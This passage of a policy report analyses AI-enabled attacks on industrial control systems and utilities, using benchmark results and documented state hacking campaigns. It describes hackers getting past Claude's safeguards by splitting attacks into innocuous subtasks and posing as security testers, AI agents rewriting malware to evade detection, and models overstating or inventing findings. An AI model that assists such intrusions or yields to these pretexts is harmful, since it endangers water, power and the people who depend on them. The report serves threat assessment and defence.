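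Each agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and limited readings from the process. This information did not include which protocol the PLC used or which stored value controlled which pump or heater. A pump command might have a readable name on one make of PLC and only a number on another. The agent had 100 actions and one hour to bring the process into a specified abnormal state and hold it there for 30 seconds.

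Five models each tried every combination of PLC and process three times. Of the 240 runs, 75 (31.3 per cent) succeeded.

| Model | Successful runs (of 48) | PLC and process pairs with at least one success (of 16) | Pairs with three successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38 (79.2%) | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 (31.3%) | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 (18.8%) | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 (16.7%) | 5 | 0 |
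| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 (10.4%) | 3 | 0 |

Two problems accounted for almost all of the 165 failures. In 98 runs, the agent never read any data from the PLC. Nearly all of these runs involved the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers, where agents got a valid reading in only 12 of 60 runs on each. On the Siemens controller, agents got a valid reading in every run.

In another 62 runs, the agent changed a value that affected the process but couldn't hold the process in the target state. The control program kept responding to the sensors, and its protective rules counteracted the change. After making a relevant change, agents succeeded in 25 of 34 runs with the single tank but only 11 of 33 with the four linked tanks, where raising one level disturbs the others.

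The models failed at different stages. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value, so its main difficulty was getting the PLC to respond. DeepSeek made a relevant change in 23 runs and upset the process for at least five seconds in 20 of them, but it held the full effect for 30 seconds in only five runs.

A little help made the task much easier for the agents. When the researchers replaced the four manufacturers' interfaces with one common interface to a software PLC, agents made a relevant change in all 60 runs and succeeded in half. In a separate comparison on the Siemens and Schneider controllers, giving agents more detailed readings of the process raised the success rate after a relevant change from 44.2 to 64.0 per cent. A state hacking unit could supply both kinds of help by writing a tool for each make of PLC and stealing a utility's operating data.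 Zhou and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar protocols and missing knowledge slow agents down but should not count as lasting protection.

The 79 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds because the required effect was fairly mild. In the single-tank test, the agent had to keep the level above 85 per cent, and the protective rules forced the level down only from 90 per cent, so the agent could succeed without overflowing the tank. The researchers had also confirmed in advance that every goal was achievable and had deliberately left the PLCs open to changes. The study included no operators and did not test equipment damage or plant-wide effects.

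The results may be too low because the researchers counted a model's refusal to take part as a failure. This could have lowered the scores of closed models with stronger safeguards. An attacker who had removed those safeguards might do better.

### CritBench and digital substations

A substation changes the voltage of electricity and switches lines on and off. In a digital substation, protective relays and other devices exchange measurements and commands over a network. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks from this setting, and its results distinguish knowledge of industrial systems from the ability to act on them.

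In 30 tasks, models read a substation's configuration files, for example to count its protective devices. In another 30, they analysed recorded network traffic. The other 21 required them to interact with a live, emulated device, for example by opening a circuit breaker or changing the limit at which a relay would act. The testers checked the device's internal state to see whether the change had happened.

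GPT-5.1 solved 86.4 per cent of the tasks overall, and the Chinese open-weight model Qwen3.5 solved 76.6 per cent. MiniMax M2.5, also Chinese, scored about the same as Qwen. The stronger models were all good at reading files but had much more trouble with live devices, where they sometimes tried to change read-only values or got stuck repeating themselves after an unfamiliar response.

Keppler and colleagues also gave the models specialised tools that handled the substation protocols for them. The table shows average scores on live tasks.

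| Model | General tools only | With substation tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% |

With the right tools, both Chinese models did better than GPT-5.1 without them. This is the clearest evidence so far that good tools can make up for a weaker model on industrial tasks. GPT-5.1 was still ahead when it had tools too, falling short on about 2 per cent of the work, compared with about 17 per cent for the Chinese models. That difference would matter in a long attack.

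The emulated devices ran real protocols but not manufacturers' own software, and they controlled no real electricity. A successful task meant only that the software recorded an open breaker. The live tasks also included a good deal of scouting, and some gave partial credit. Keppler and colleagues report low success on the most serious actions, such as disabling a protective function. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.1's near-perfect average unless most of those failures came from weaker models or from runs without the tools.

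### Cooling Tower and the Booz Allen tests

PLCBench begins at the controller, and CritBench tests separate skills. AISI's Cooling Tower, a cyber range focused on OT, is closer to a whole operation because the model must also get through ordinary IT sections.

The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested, in April 2026, could not complete Cooling Tower. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI cautioned that this didn't show the model was bad at OT, because it had got stuck in the IT sections. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version, tested by May, completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so.

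An improvement that large between two versions of one model, a few weeks apart, shows how quickly an industrial result can go out of date. But it may be weak evidence about industrial skill, because better IT skills could explain all of the improvement if IT was the first version's only obstacle. The range also had no defenders, and ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate.

Booz Allen, a large US government contractor that sells cybersecurity services, reported faster results in October. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests in the company's isolated OT laboratory, where AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. In one, a model that had broken in at the edge of the network reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. The models moved physical equipment and changed their approach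 when blocked.

The sixteen minutes in the Booz Allen result are not directly comparable to the seven months that some attackers have spent on reconnaissance, which included learning a real plant well enough to plan an attack on it and staying hidden throughout. Moving a piece of equipment in a laboratory requires much less. The result is good evidence that unfamiliar industrial networks no longer delay the best models for long, but it is weak evidence about what they could do to a staffed plant.

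### The Frenos study

In October 2026 Frenos, a company that sells industrial security products, published a study of ten AI models. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company ran nearly 17,000 tests. In 2,520 of them, the models received information about a possible target and had to construct a complete attack plan to reach a particular objective.

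Three models each succeeded in roughly 90 per cent of attempts. The strongest foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2 per cent, and the strongest American open-weight model in 5.2 per cent. Three other models that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 per cent, less than the strongest foreign open-weight model.

Frenos measured only planning. A plan that looks complete can still fail at the first controller that doesn't respond as expected, which is where 98 of the PLCBench runs ended. The models also started with information that a real attacker would have had to collect. However, Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that the researchers had used a fairly simple harness and that a better one could have improved the results, a view that CritBench supports.

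Frenos did not name the models, so nobody can work out a lag from the results or test the same models again. The foreign open-weight model may well be Chinese, since the best ones are, and the top three models may not all be American. Frenos also benefits if utilities are worried about AI. The study is still worth considering, but PLCBench deserves more weight because its researchers named the models and scored them from independent records of what the equipment did.

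### Does AI mostly help attackers who are already skilled?

Cary and Cebul wrote in 2020 that modelling an industrial process with machine learning would "make the good attackers better" but wouldn't help less sophisticated ones, so only states that could already attack industrial systems would benefit.

They based this on the machine learning of the time. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on operating records from a water treatment testbed. They then tried random combinations of settings on the model and found 27 that made a simulated tank overflow. The attacks also worked on the real testbed. In another experiment, researchers trained a system to produce false sensor readings that changed the quality of the treated water without setting off the intrusion alarm.

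An attacker using such methods would have had to steal the plant's data, train a specialised model, write code for the plant's protocols and put that code in the right place. Machine learning added to the skills required. An unskilled attacker could do none of this, so Cary and Cebul were right about the technology they examined.

The user of a language-model agent describes a goal in ordinary words, and the agent writes the code and learns about the equipment by trial and error. In PLCBench, GPT-5.5 worked out unfamiliar protocols and processes, which Cary and Cebul had expected to require expertise. Their claim that unsophisticated attackers would gain nothing no longer holds, at least for simple effects on a PLC the attacker can already reach.

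Their claim that skilled attackers gain the most may still be right, depending on how the gain is measured. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI raises a skilled team's chance of causing a serious outage from 20 to 50 per cent and a novice's from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The novice's chance has risen 50-fold and the skilled team's only 2.5-fold, but the skilled team has gained 30 percentage points and the novice about 5. The percentage-point gain matters more to a government worried about a planned attack by China, while the 50-fold increase matters more to a small utility that might face hundreds of novices.

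Skilled attackers can also reach PLCs that aren't exposed to the internet, supply the model with stolen drawings and purpose-built tools, and recognise when an agent's plan would trip a safety system. A report by the industrial security firm Dragos, covered in Process Online's *OT cyber adversaries increasing real-world impact* (2026), found that a group it calls Kamacite had systematically mapped control loops across US infrastructure throughout 2025. Attackers with such a map could give an agent much of the information that the PLCBench agents had to find for themselves.

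### The US–China gap on industrial tasks

AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones on office networks. No comparable estimate exists for industrial systems. Tests on those systems report scores rather than a lag in months, and almost all of the scores show a wide gap.

| Test | Best US model | Best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (browser software) | 76.2% (average of top models) | 32% |
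| PLCBench | 79.2% | 18.8% |
| CritBench, live tasks, general tools | 60.1% | 31.2% |
| CritBench, live tasks, substation tools | 98.1% | 82.6% |

The percentages come from different tasks and different models, so they can't show whether the gap is larger for industrial systems than for IT. But they make it unlikely that Chinese models have a strength in industrial attacks that the IT tests missed.

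PLCBench results hint that the gap may be wider for less familiar equipment. Kimi succeeded in 9 of 24 runs with the Siemens and Schneider controllers and DeepSeek in 5 of 24, but neither ever succeeded with the Beckhoff or Mitsubishi controllers. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 23 of 24 runs with Siemens and Schneider and 15 of 24 with Beckhoff and Mitsubishi. Models have less public material to learn from when a protocol is obscure, which could handicap weaker models more. But Sonnet 5, an American model, did no better than Kimi with the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers, so country of origin doesn't fully explain the difference.

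These scores can't be converted into a lag in months either, because Zhou and colleagues included no older American models to compare with the Chinese ones. But on CritBench's live tasks, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5 scored below GPT-5.1 even though they were released a few months after it, so they lagged by at least that long and possibly much longer.

The results also predate newer models. Moonshot has released Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro since Kimi K2.7, and OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra since GPT-5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro's result against Mythos 5 came from simulated corporate networks, as Martin reported, and so did the Astra models' success on Zero Energy. Neither result shows what the newest models would do with a PLC.

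Like AISI's ranges, the industrial tests measured models working alone. Chinese state hackers have engineers and can buy the same controllers as anyone else (a Chinese university ran PLCBench). If they wrote good tools for the most common controller brands, their models' disadvantage on the first PLCBench obstacle might largely disappear, much as it did when every model used the common interface. Their models would still have more trouble than GPT-5.5 sustaining an effect, unless an engineer took over that part.

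Nobody has measured how far human help would narrow the gap, but a fair test would be straightforward to design. Testers could give the same experienced team a Chinese model for some plants and an American one for others, while operators tried to keep the process running.

### Local, regional and national failures

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small and separate. If an attacker stops the pumps in one town, the next town still has water. A local failure can be serious for a hospital or a factory, but a neighbouring utility can lend staff and equipment.

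Attackers can cause many local failures at once without causing a regional one. The water intrusions of July 2026 reached at least 12 states because the same weakness existed in many places, but each utility's problem was separate. Attackers using this approach can tolerate a high rate of failed attempts because they don't care much which towns lose water.

To cause a regional failure, an attacker usually has to hit particular targets at the same time. At PLCBench's success rates, GPT-5.5 would succeed at about 40 of 50 controllers with one independent attempt at each, and Kimi K2.7 at about 9. If the attack needed five particular controllers at once, GPT-5.5 would get all five about 31 per cent of the time (0.792⁵) and Kimi about 0.02 per cent (0.188⁵).

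| Attack | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 scattered controllers, one attempt each | about 40 succeed | about 9 succeed |
| Five particular controllers, all required | 31% chance | 0.02% chance |

A weaker model is thus still dangerous in the scattered attack, though nearly useless for the coordinated one. The figures are only an illustration, because PLCBench's mild effects are not outages and real attackers can retry. Years of pre-positioning also give attackers time to prepare each target separately, which greatly raises the odds that a coordinated attack succeeds. The American lead in models should matter most for coordinated attacks that an adversary has not prepared in advance.

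Shared equipment and suppliers could make it easier to coordinate attacks on many sites. The safety device that hackers attacked in Saudi Arabia was in use at 18,000 other sites, although Cary and Cebul note that the malware would have needed changes to work elsewhere. A contractor may have remote access to dozens of utilities, and one electricity control room may operate hundreds of substations. The hackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 used the operators' workstations, so they didn't have to break into each substation. Cary and Cebul expected attacks across many sites to be disruptive rather than destructive, because physical damage depends on details that differ from site to site. AI agents that can learn those details on the spot weaken this argument, but no public test has shown an agent doing so at several real sites.

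Electrical failures can also spread, unlike failures in water systems. Grid operators plan for the loss of any one large component, so a single failed line or generator shouldn't cause a blackout. Several losses at once can overload the remaining lines, which then disconnect to prevent damage. In August 2003, without any attack, a few line failures in Ohio and a software fault that disabled a control room's alarms grew into a blackout affecting about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. To cause a similar blackout, an attacker would have to understand how power was flowing on the day of the attack, and a wrong guess might cause only a local outage.

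An attacker who controlled enough small generating sites at once could also affect a grid. Dragos, in a report covered by Process Online, said that a group it calls Electrum had targeted distributed energy systems in Poland in a deliberate attempt to affect operations. The attack, in December 2025, hit about 30 wind and solar farms. Grid operators lost contact with some of them, but the farms kept generating and there was no blackout.

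A national failure would require attackers to bring down several regions and keep them down. The mainland United States has three largely separate grids, and no cyberattack has caused a long nationwide outage in any country of comparable size. None of the AI tests comes close to measuring the ability to cause such an outage. Most involve one controller, one device or one small network, and the longest effect PLCBench required lasted 30 seconds.

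China might be able to delay American forces in a war over Taiwan by attacking a handful of ports and bases, which is much more plausible than an attack on the whole country. To keep a site down for longer, the attackers would probably have to damage equipment that is hard to replace. Large transformers are the usual worry because a new one can take more than a year to arrive. To destroy one through its controls, the attackers would have to defeat the protective relays around it, and some of the protection may not be on the network.

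## How state-backed groups have used AI in real operations

In publicly known cases, state hackers have used AI mostly for spying, and none has used it to destroy a transformer or black out a region. The best-documented operations show that they can already hand over much of an intrusion to a model. There is less evidence about American utilities. US agencies have shown that someone used AI to prepare attacks on industrial controllers, but not that AI caused any of the disruption in the summer of 2026.

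### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations. It spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins.

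The hackers had built software that split each attack into small technical tasks, which looked harmless one at a time, and gave them to several copies of Claude. They also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude mapped networks, found and exploited flaws, collected passwords, and sorted stolen data by its likely intelligence value.

People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to exploitation, using stolen passwords, and deciding which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work.

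Anthropic estimates, based on the volume and pace of requests, that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The figure therefore reflects Claude's share of the activity better than its contribution to the result. For example, a few minutes spent choosing the right target may matter more than hours of scanning.

Claude often overstated its findings, such as by presenting public information as a critical discovery, and occasionally invented things, such as passwords that didn't work. The hackers had to check all its results. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

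Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* reported that some outside researchers doubted the campaign's effectiveness because of these errors, and some criticised the quality of the AI-written malware. Others wanted Anthropic to publish more, such as sample prompts. Anthropic's account is convincing on how the hackers used Claude, because the company could see their requests, but less convincing on who they were, because it published no evidence of their identity that outsiders could check.

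Before this campaign, security experts had thought fully autonomous attacks were 12 to 18 months away, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). GTG-1002's attacks were not fully autonomous, because people still approved each stage. Hackers came closer to full autonomy ten months later in Taiwan.

### The July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government

In August 2026 the Israeli security firm Dream described an attack in which suspected Chinese hackers used open-source models and publicly available agent software. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* called it the first publicly known autonomous AI hack of a government target.

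The attack lasted from 1 to 4 July and came in 12 waves, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. The AI agents started from a single government website, mapped 21 connected systems, took control of 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records. Paganini (2026) reported in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* that there were eight agents and that they switched tactics when one failed. Between waves, the agents searched public research for weaknesses in the kinds of system they had encountered.

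SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reported that the agents also caught and discarded seven of their own false findings, a job that GTG-1002's operators had to do themselves. The improvement may come as much from the harness as from the models. Dream stressed that a system like this takes more work than just running a model, because somebody has to tune how the agents coordinate and make decisions, so skilled people had done a lot of work before the four days began.

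According to Dream, the agents then scanned government IT suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses. Scanning falls far short of breaking into a power station's controls, but this is still the clearest public case of autonomous agents looking for a way into a country's energy sector.

Dream learned of the attack from an online archive of nearly 1,400 of the operation's files. The files are good evidence of what the agents did, but the link to China remains a suspicion. The attack matters for the comparison between China and the United States because the hackers, whoever they were, got into a government's systems without the best American models.

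### Other Chinese operations

Researchers at the security firm Hunt found another espionage campaign in which hackers relied on Claude Code and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cyber Security News' *Chinese Hackers Embed Claude Code and DeepSeek in AI-Powered Government Cyberattacks* (2026) reported that the hackers had left a folder open on the internet containing attack scripts, victims' source code and notes in simplified Chinese. The notes suggest that the hackers used Chinese, but don't show who employed them.

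The same uncertainty applies to GTG-10007, Anthropic's name for a group in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic thinks the group's Chinese-speaking members probably live in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another.

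The group targeted about 50 organisations, including some in energy. It stole student data from an education company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency, and got into a retailer's live systems. Its agents also searched around the clock for unknown flaws in security products and network devices. One automated process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

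Anthropic describes this as espionage and found that the group's automated collection of public documents matched state intelligence priorities. But the members aimed most of their hands-on intrusions at victims in China, which would be odd for an ordinary foreign intelligence operation. They may have been contractors, trainees or freelancers hoping to sell what they found. If students can run such a programme, a state unit with more money and its own models presumably can too.

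Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two smaller cases from May. A suspected Chinese group used agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity company. Another group, APT27, used Google's Gemini model to speed up work on software that was probably for managing a relay network. Volt Typhoon depends on this kind of network to disguise itself.

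### Attacks on American utilities

The best evidence of AI use against American infrastructure is the August 2026 advisory on Siemens controllers. The attackers disguised their AI-written scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. The sectors they targeted most included energy, water, chemicals, food and manufacturing. According to CyberScoop's *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn*, Michael Garcia, a former CISA official, called the advisory the first he had seen from CISA that described AI scripts aimed at operational technology.

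The agencies reported no destructive attacks, but scouting alone can help attackers. Brian Proctor, chief executive of Frenos, told CyberScoop that an attacker who has mapped the data in a controller knows what normal operation looks like, and therefore "what an operator would fail to notice".

The July attacks on water utilities did far more harm, but AI's involvement in them is an assumption. CPO Magazine reported that CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed water-sector systems that attackers targeted that month. OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) described outages in New Jersey and Michigan, and a pump station failure outside Atlanta that led to a brief boil-water notice.

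Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* called the AI-script activity "likely linked" to those attacks. Even if the same people did both, they could have locked operators out of PLCs in July without a model's help. In December, Monitum OT's *Dragos says Iran-linked water utility malware was simple and likely AI-written* (2026) relayed a press report of an assessment by the industrial security firm Dragos. It gave no details and did not name the utility, so it is weak evidence about July, but it is a reason not to rule out AI.

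Iran-linked hackers owe much of their success to patient preparation. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team. Over 18 months, the group CyberAv3ngers rented more than 65 servers and equipped them with the engineering software plant staff use, so its connections looked like an engineer's ordinary work. It learned to copy a controller's files, rewrite its logic and falsify the readings operators see. The controllers were reachable from the internet, so the group did not need a zero-day. AI could have shortened this work, but a determined team could have done all of it without AI.

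| Activity in 2026 | Evidence that attackers used AI | Reported effect | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on water controllers before April | none published | disruption in some cases | US agencies blamed Iranian-affiliated hackers |
| July attacks on water utilities | assumed from later activity | lost pressure, boil-water notices, manual operation | Iran suspected |
| Scripts aimed at Siemens PLCs, August | stated by five US agencies | scouting and testing | no attacker named |
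| British power plant, around the start of the July attacks | none published | four-day shutdown | Iran-backed, according to The Telegraph |

The first row comes from a joint advisory that EPA (2026) announced on 7 April. It is less clear who carried out the July attacks. On 4 August, the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) reported that the federal government had not officially confirmed who was responsible. Two weeks later, CyberScoop wrote that the government had blamed Iran.

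Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents. Nobody has said publicly what type of plant the hackers attacked in Britain or which devices they reached. The shutdown did not affect the wider power supply. There is no public report of an AI-assisted outage at an American power company.

### Russian, Iranian and North Korean use

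A group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 ran the most capable Russian operation in the company's 2026 report. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and were especially interested in military drones. They stole email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

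The group used AI at every stage, from researching targets to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents monitored whether security products had begun to recognise the group's malware. When one did, the agents rewrote and retested the malware until it went undetected. The human operators mostly refined these automated processes and directed the intrusions.

Defenders have long relied on hackers having to spend time replacing malware once security companies learn to recognise it. Anthropic argues that automation could reverse this advantage, "at least in theory", by letting attackers change their tools faster than defenders can update their products. It has not published data on how often the rewritten malware succeeded.

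Google found a simpler Russian use of AI in malware aimed at Ukrainian organisations. The hackers had padded the malware with harmless AI-written code to hide its purpose. In one program, this code checked the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times.

The Iranian cases that AI firms have documented are mostly research and surveillance. The state-backed group APT42 used AI to look for official email addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reported that people linked to the Iranian government used Claude for surveillance, as did others linked to China and Mali. Neither case involves industrial equipment, so the firms' reports provide no evidence that Iran used AI against water utilities.

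North Korean hackers have used AI for more technical work. Google saw the group APT45 send Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check that attacks on them worked. Google thinks it would be impractical to build up so many attacks without AI. Security Affairs reported that another group, UNC2970, used Gemini to gather intelligence on its targets. OffSeq's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) lists cryptocurrency theft among the uses that Google saw by September, which fits North Korea's record before AI.

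Google's assessments became more serious over the year. In February it had not seen state groups gain any breakthrough capability, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*. By September it was describing groups that built AI into several stages of an attack, Gizmodo reported. Google's research still described an incremental shift rather than a jump to fully autonomous attacks, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

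### Faster attacks by familiar methods

Anthropic found no entirely new kind of attack in its 2026 cases. The hackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices, exposed services and deceptive emails, and GTG-1002 had relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools. AI mainly made the attacks faster. In the second quarter of 2026, Google saw attackers plan, build and carry out a mass password-theft campaign in less than six hours.

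Automation also lets a small group try many more targets, even if it fails against most of them. The table also includes two attackers with no known state backing, a hacktivist in Anthropic's report and a Chinese-speaking criminal described in CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026).

| Operation | Organisations or systems targeted | Known breaches |
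|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | about 30 | a handful |
| GTG-10007 | about 50 | at least 3 |
| Hacktivist using Claude | 42 | at least 14 |
| Criminal using DeepSeek | more than 460 scanned | at least 3 |

These success rates aren't comparable, because a quick scan is a much weaker attempt than a sustained intrusion. But a low success rate matters less when attempts are cheap. An attack is worth trying if

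*p* × *v* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of success, *v* is the value of success to the attacker and *c* is the cost of the attempt. Suppose a small water utility is worth $20,000 to an attacker who has a 5 per cent chance of getting in. The attempt is worth $1,000 on average. If it takes $5,000 of a skilled hacker's time, the attacker will leave the utility alone. If an agent can do it for $50, the attacker will try, even though the chance of success is no higher. Anthropic shares Meserole's expectation that cheaper attacks will draw hackers to targets that used to be marginal.

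Greater AI autonomy does not make each breach more serious. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the worst compromises it found. Hackers have also kept control of the decisions that matter most to them, such as whom to attack and what to do with the results. For sabotage, those decisions include when to act, and a government planning for a war over Taiwan is unlikely to leave the timing to an AI agent.

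Models well short of the American frontier have already been good enough for these hackers to steal data from organisations with ordinary weaknesses. Anthropic's cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which Hunt found in an espionage campaign, was at least five months behind the best American models at hacking when it came out.

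### Do ordinary defences still work?

Some security experts think fears of AI hacking go beyond the evidence. Johnson interviewed several of them for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026), after a series of incidents in which AI companies' own agents broke into outside systems. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne took the incidents seriously but objected to the "magical thinking" that AI will be able to hack, and therefore control, everything. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, rejected a warning from Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, saying it didn't explain how the swarm would break in, persist or escape law enforcement.

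Most of this argument is about runaway agents, and parts of it don't apply to state hackers. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, recommended that companies monitor their agents and limit what they are allowed to do, but a hacking unit running its own copy of a model has no reason to follow that advice. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, pointed out that a frontier model can't escape and run just anywhere because it needs extremely expensive computers, which a state can buy.

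The sceptics' more general point is that existing defences work against well-known weaknesses, and the real cases mostly support it. The agencies' advice on the AI-written scripts was to take PLCs off the internet, install updates, set passwords and watch for unusual connections. These measures work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the attack. Garcia noted that the agencies did not recommend using AI in response.

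Defences that don't depend on recognising an attack are holding up better than others. Examples include separating the control network from the office network and keeping staff who can run the pumps by hand. Software that looks for known malware is less useful against a group like GTG-20006, and vendors can't patch a flaw that only GTG-10007 knows about.

Many utilities lack these protections. Lasky (2026), in *America's Water Systems Are Still Too Exposed to Cyberattack*, blames a security gap that technology, regulation and resources have all failed to close. CISA's count of more than 100 exposed systems supports this, as each was breaking the most basic rule in the agencies' advice. Just Security makes a similar point about "cyber poor" organisations, such as local hospitals and schools, which can't afford up-to-date defences. The sceptics are probably right that a well-run utility can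 withstand most of the attacks seen so far, but a town whose pump controller is connected to an unprotected cellular modem is still exposed.

### What public cases leave out

Investigators found these operations through a few limited sources. Anthropic can see how people misuse Claude, and Google can see how they misuse Gemini, but neither can see what a hacking unit does with a model on its own computers. Just Security argues that Anthropic could discover and stop GTG-1002 only because the group was using a closed model. Many public cases involve Claude partly because Anthropic looks for them and publishes what it finds, so the number of cases is a poor guide to which models hackers prefer.

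Other cases became public through carelessness. Dream had an archive of the hackers' files, and Hunt found an open folder. The criminal using DeepSeek was exposed when the AI agent mistakenly revealed its own working files. Groups that make such mistakes are probably less careful than the best state hackers, so those hackers may be able to do more than the public record shows.

The companies also have commercial interests, since security firms benefit when customers worry about AI attacks and Anthropic promotes Claude as a tool for defenders. This is a reason to be careful with words like "first" and "autonomous", though the companies have also published details that weaken their claims, such as the fact that Claude made up passwords.

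The public record contains more cases of espionage than sabotage, and the real gap may be even larger, because victims often miss data theft but would notice a dry water tower. AI's role in sabotage is harder to detect than the sabotage itself, because an engineer who finds that a controller's password has been changed can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the script that changed it. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, warned that AI-written malware will also make it harder to link separate attacks to one group.

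Pre-positioning is the hardest activity to see, since a hacker who is saving access for a war tries to avoid notice. Volt Typhoon had been inside some American networks for at least five years before US agencies disclosed it. If a Chinese group used AI to get into a utility in 2026 and stayed hidden for five years, the public would not hear about it until 2031.

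## When model security matters less than anticipation

An American AI company that protects its model well may only make an adversary wait a few months for an equally capable one. Utilities benefit from the wait if they spend it fixing their weaknesses, which they are less likely to do if they don't expect an attack. The argument has four premises:

1. An adversary can attack with a model that no particular US company controls.
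2. Securing one company's model therefore mainly buys time.
3. Time reduces the harm only if defenders use it.
4. Defenders use it only if they expect the attack.

If all four are true, one company's security can postpone an unexpected attack but does little to reduce the harm.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so society also has to adapt. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time between a frontier model's appearance and the arrival of widely available equivalents an "adaptation buffer". Toner was writing about terrorists and similar attackers, who have to wait until an ability becomes cheap. A state can pay for it sooner, so defenders have less time to prepare for a state's attack.

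### How well the premises hold

OpenAI's newest models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download and no American company controls, failed every attempt at it. Until another developer's models match them, OpenAI's security largely determines who has that ability.

How much model security helps also depends on the attacker. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model of AI releases to show that withholding an AI model delays only people who can't get a comparable one another way. In the paper's baseline, a sophisticated adversary takes a little over a year on average to get a substitute, and ordinary defenders take about 17 months. After one year, the adversary has a 61 per cent chance of having one and the defenders have a 50 per cent chance, so withholding the model delays the defenders more. Commey assumed these rates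 rather than measuring them. Opportunistic attackers rarely look for a substitute, so security does more to stop them than to stop China, at least until somebody publishes a comparable model.

There is good evidence that securing one model mostly just delays adversaries. RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, argues that Anthropic's Mythos belongs to a class of tools that will probably spread, so containing one model won't be enough. About four and a half months after Mythos 5 was released, Moonshot matched it on simulated networks. The delay can be even shorter, because an adversary will take the earliest available route to the capability, through any company.

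Utilities sometimes benefit from a delay without doing anything. If a browser maker fixes a flaw before attackers find it, the update may install itself on a billing clerk's computer overnight. A water plant has to schedule updates to its programmable logic controllers (PLCs), so a delay helps much less there unless the staff act.

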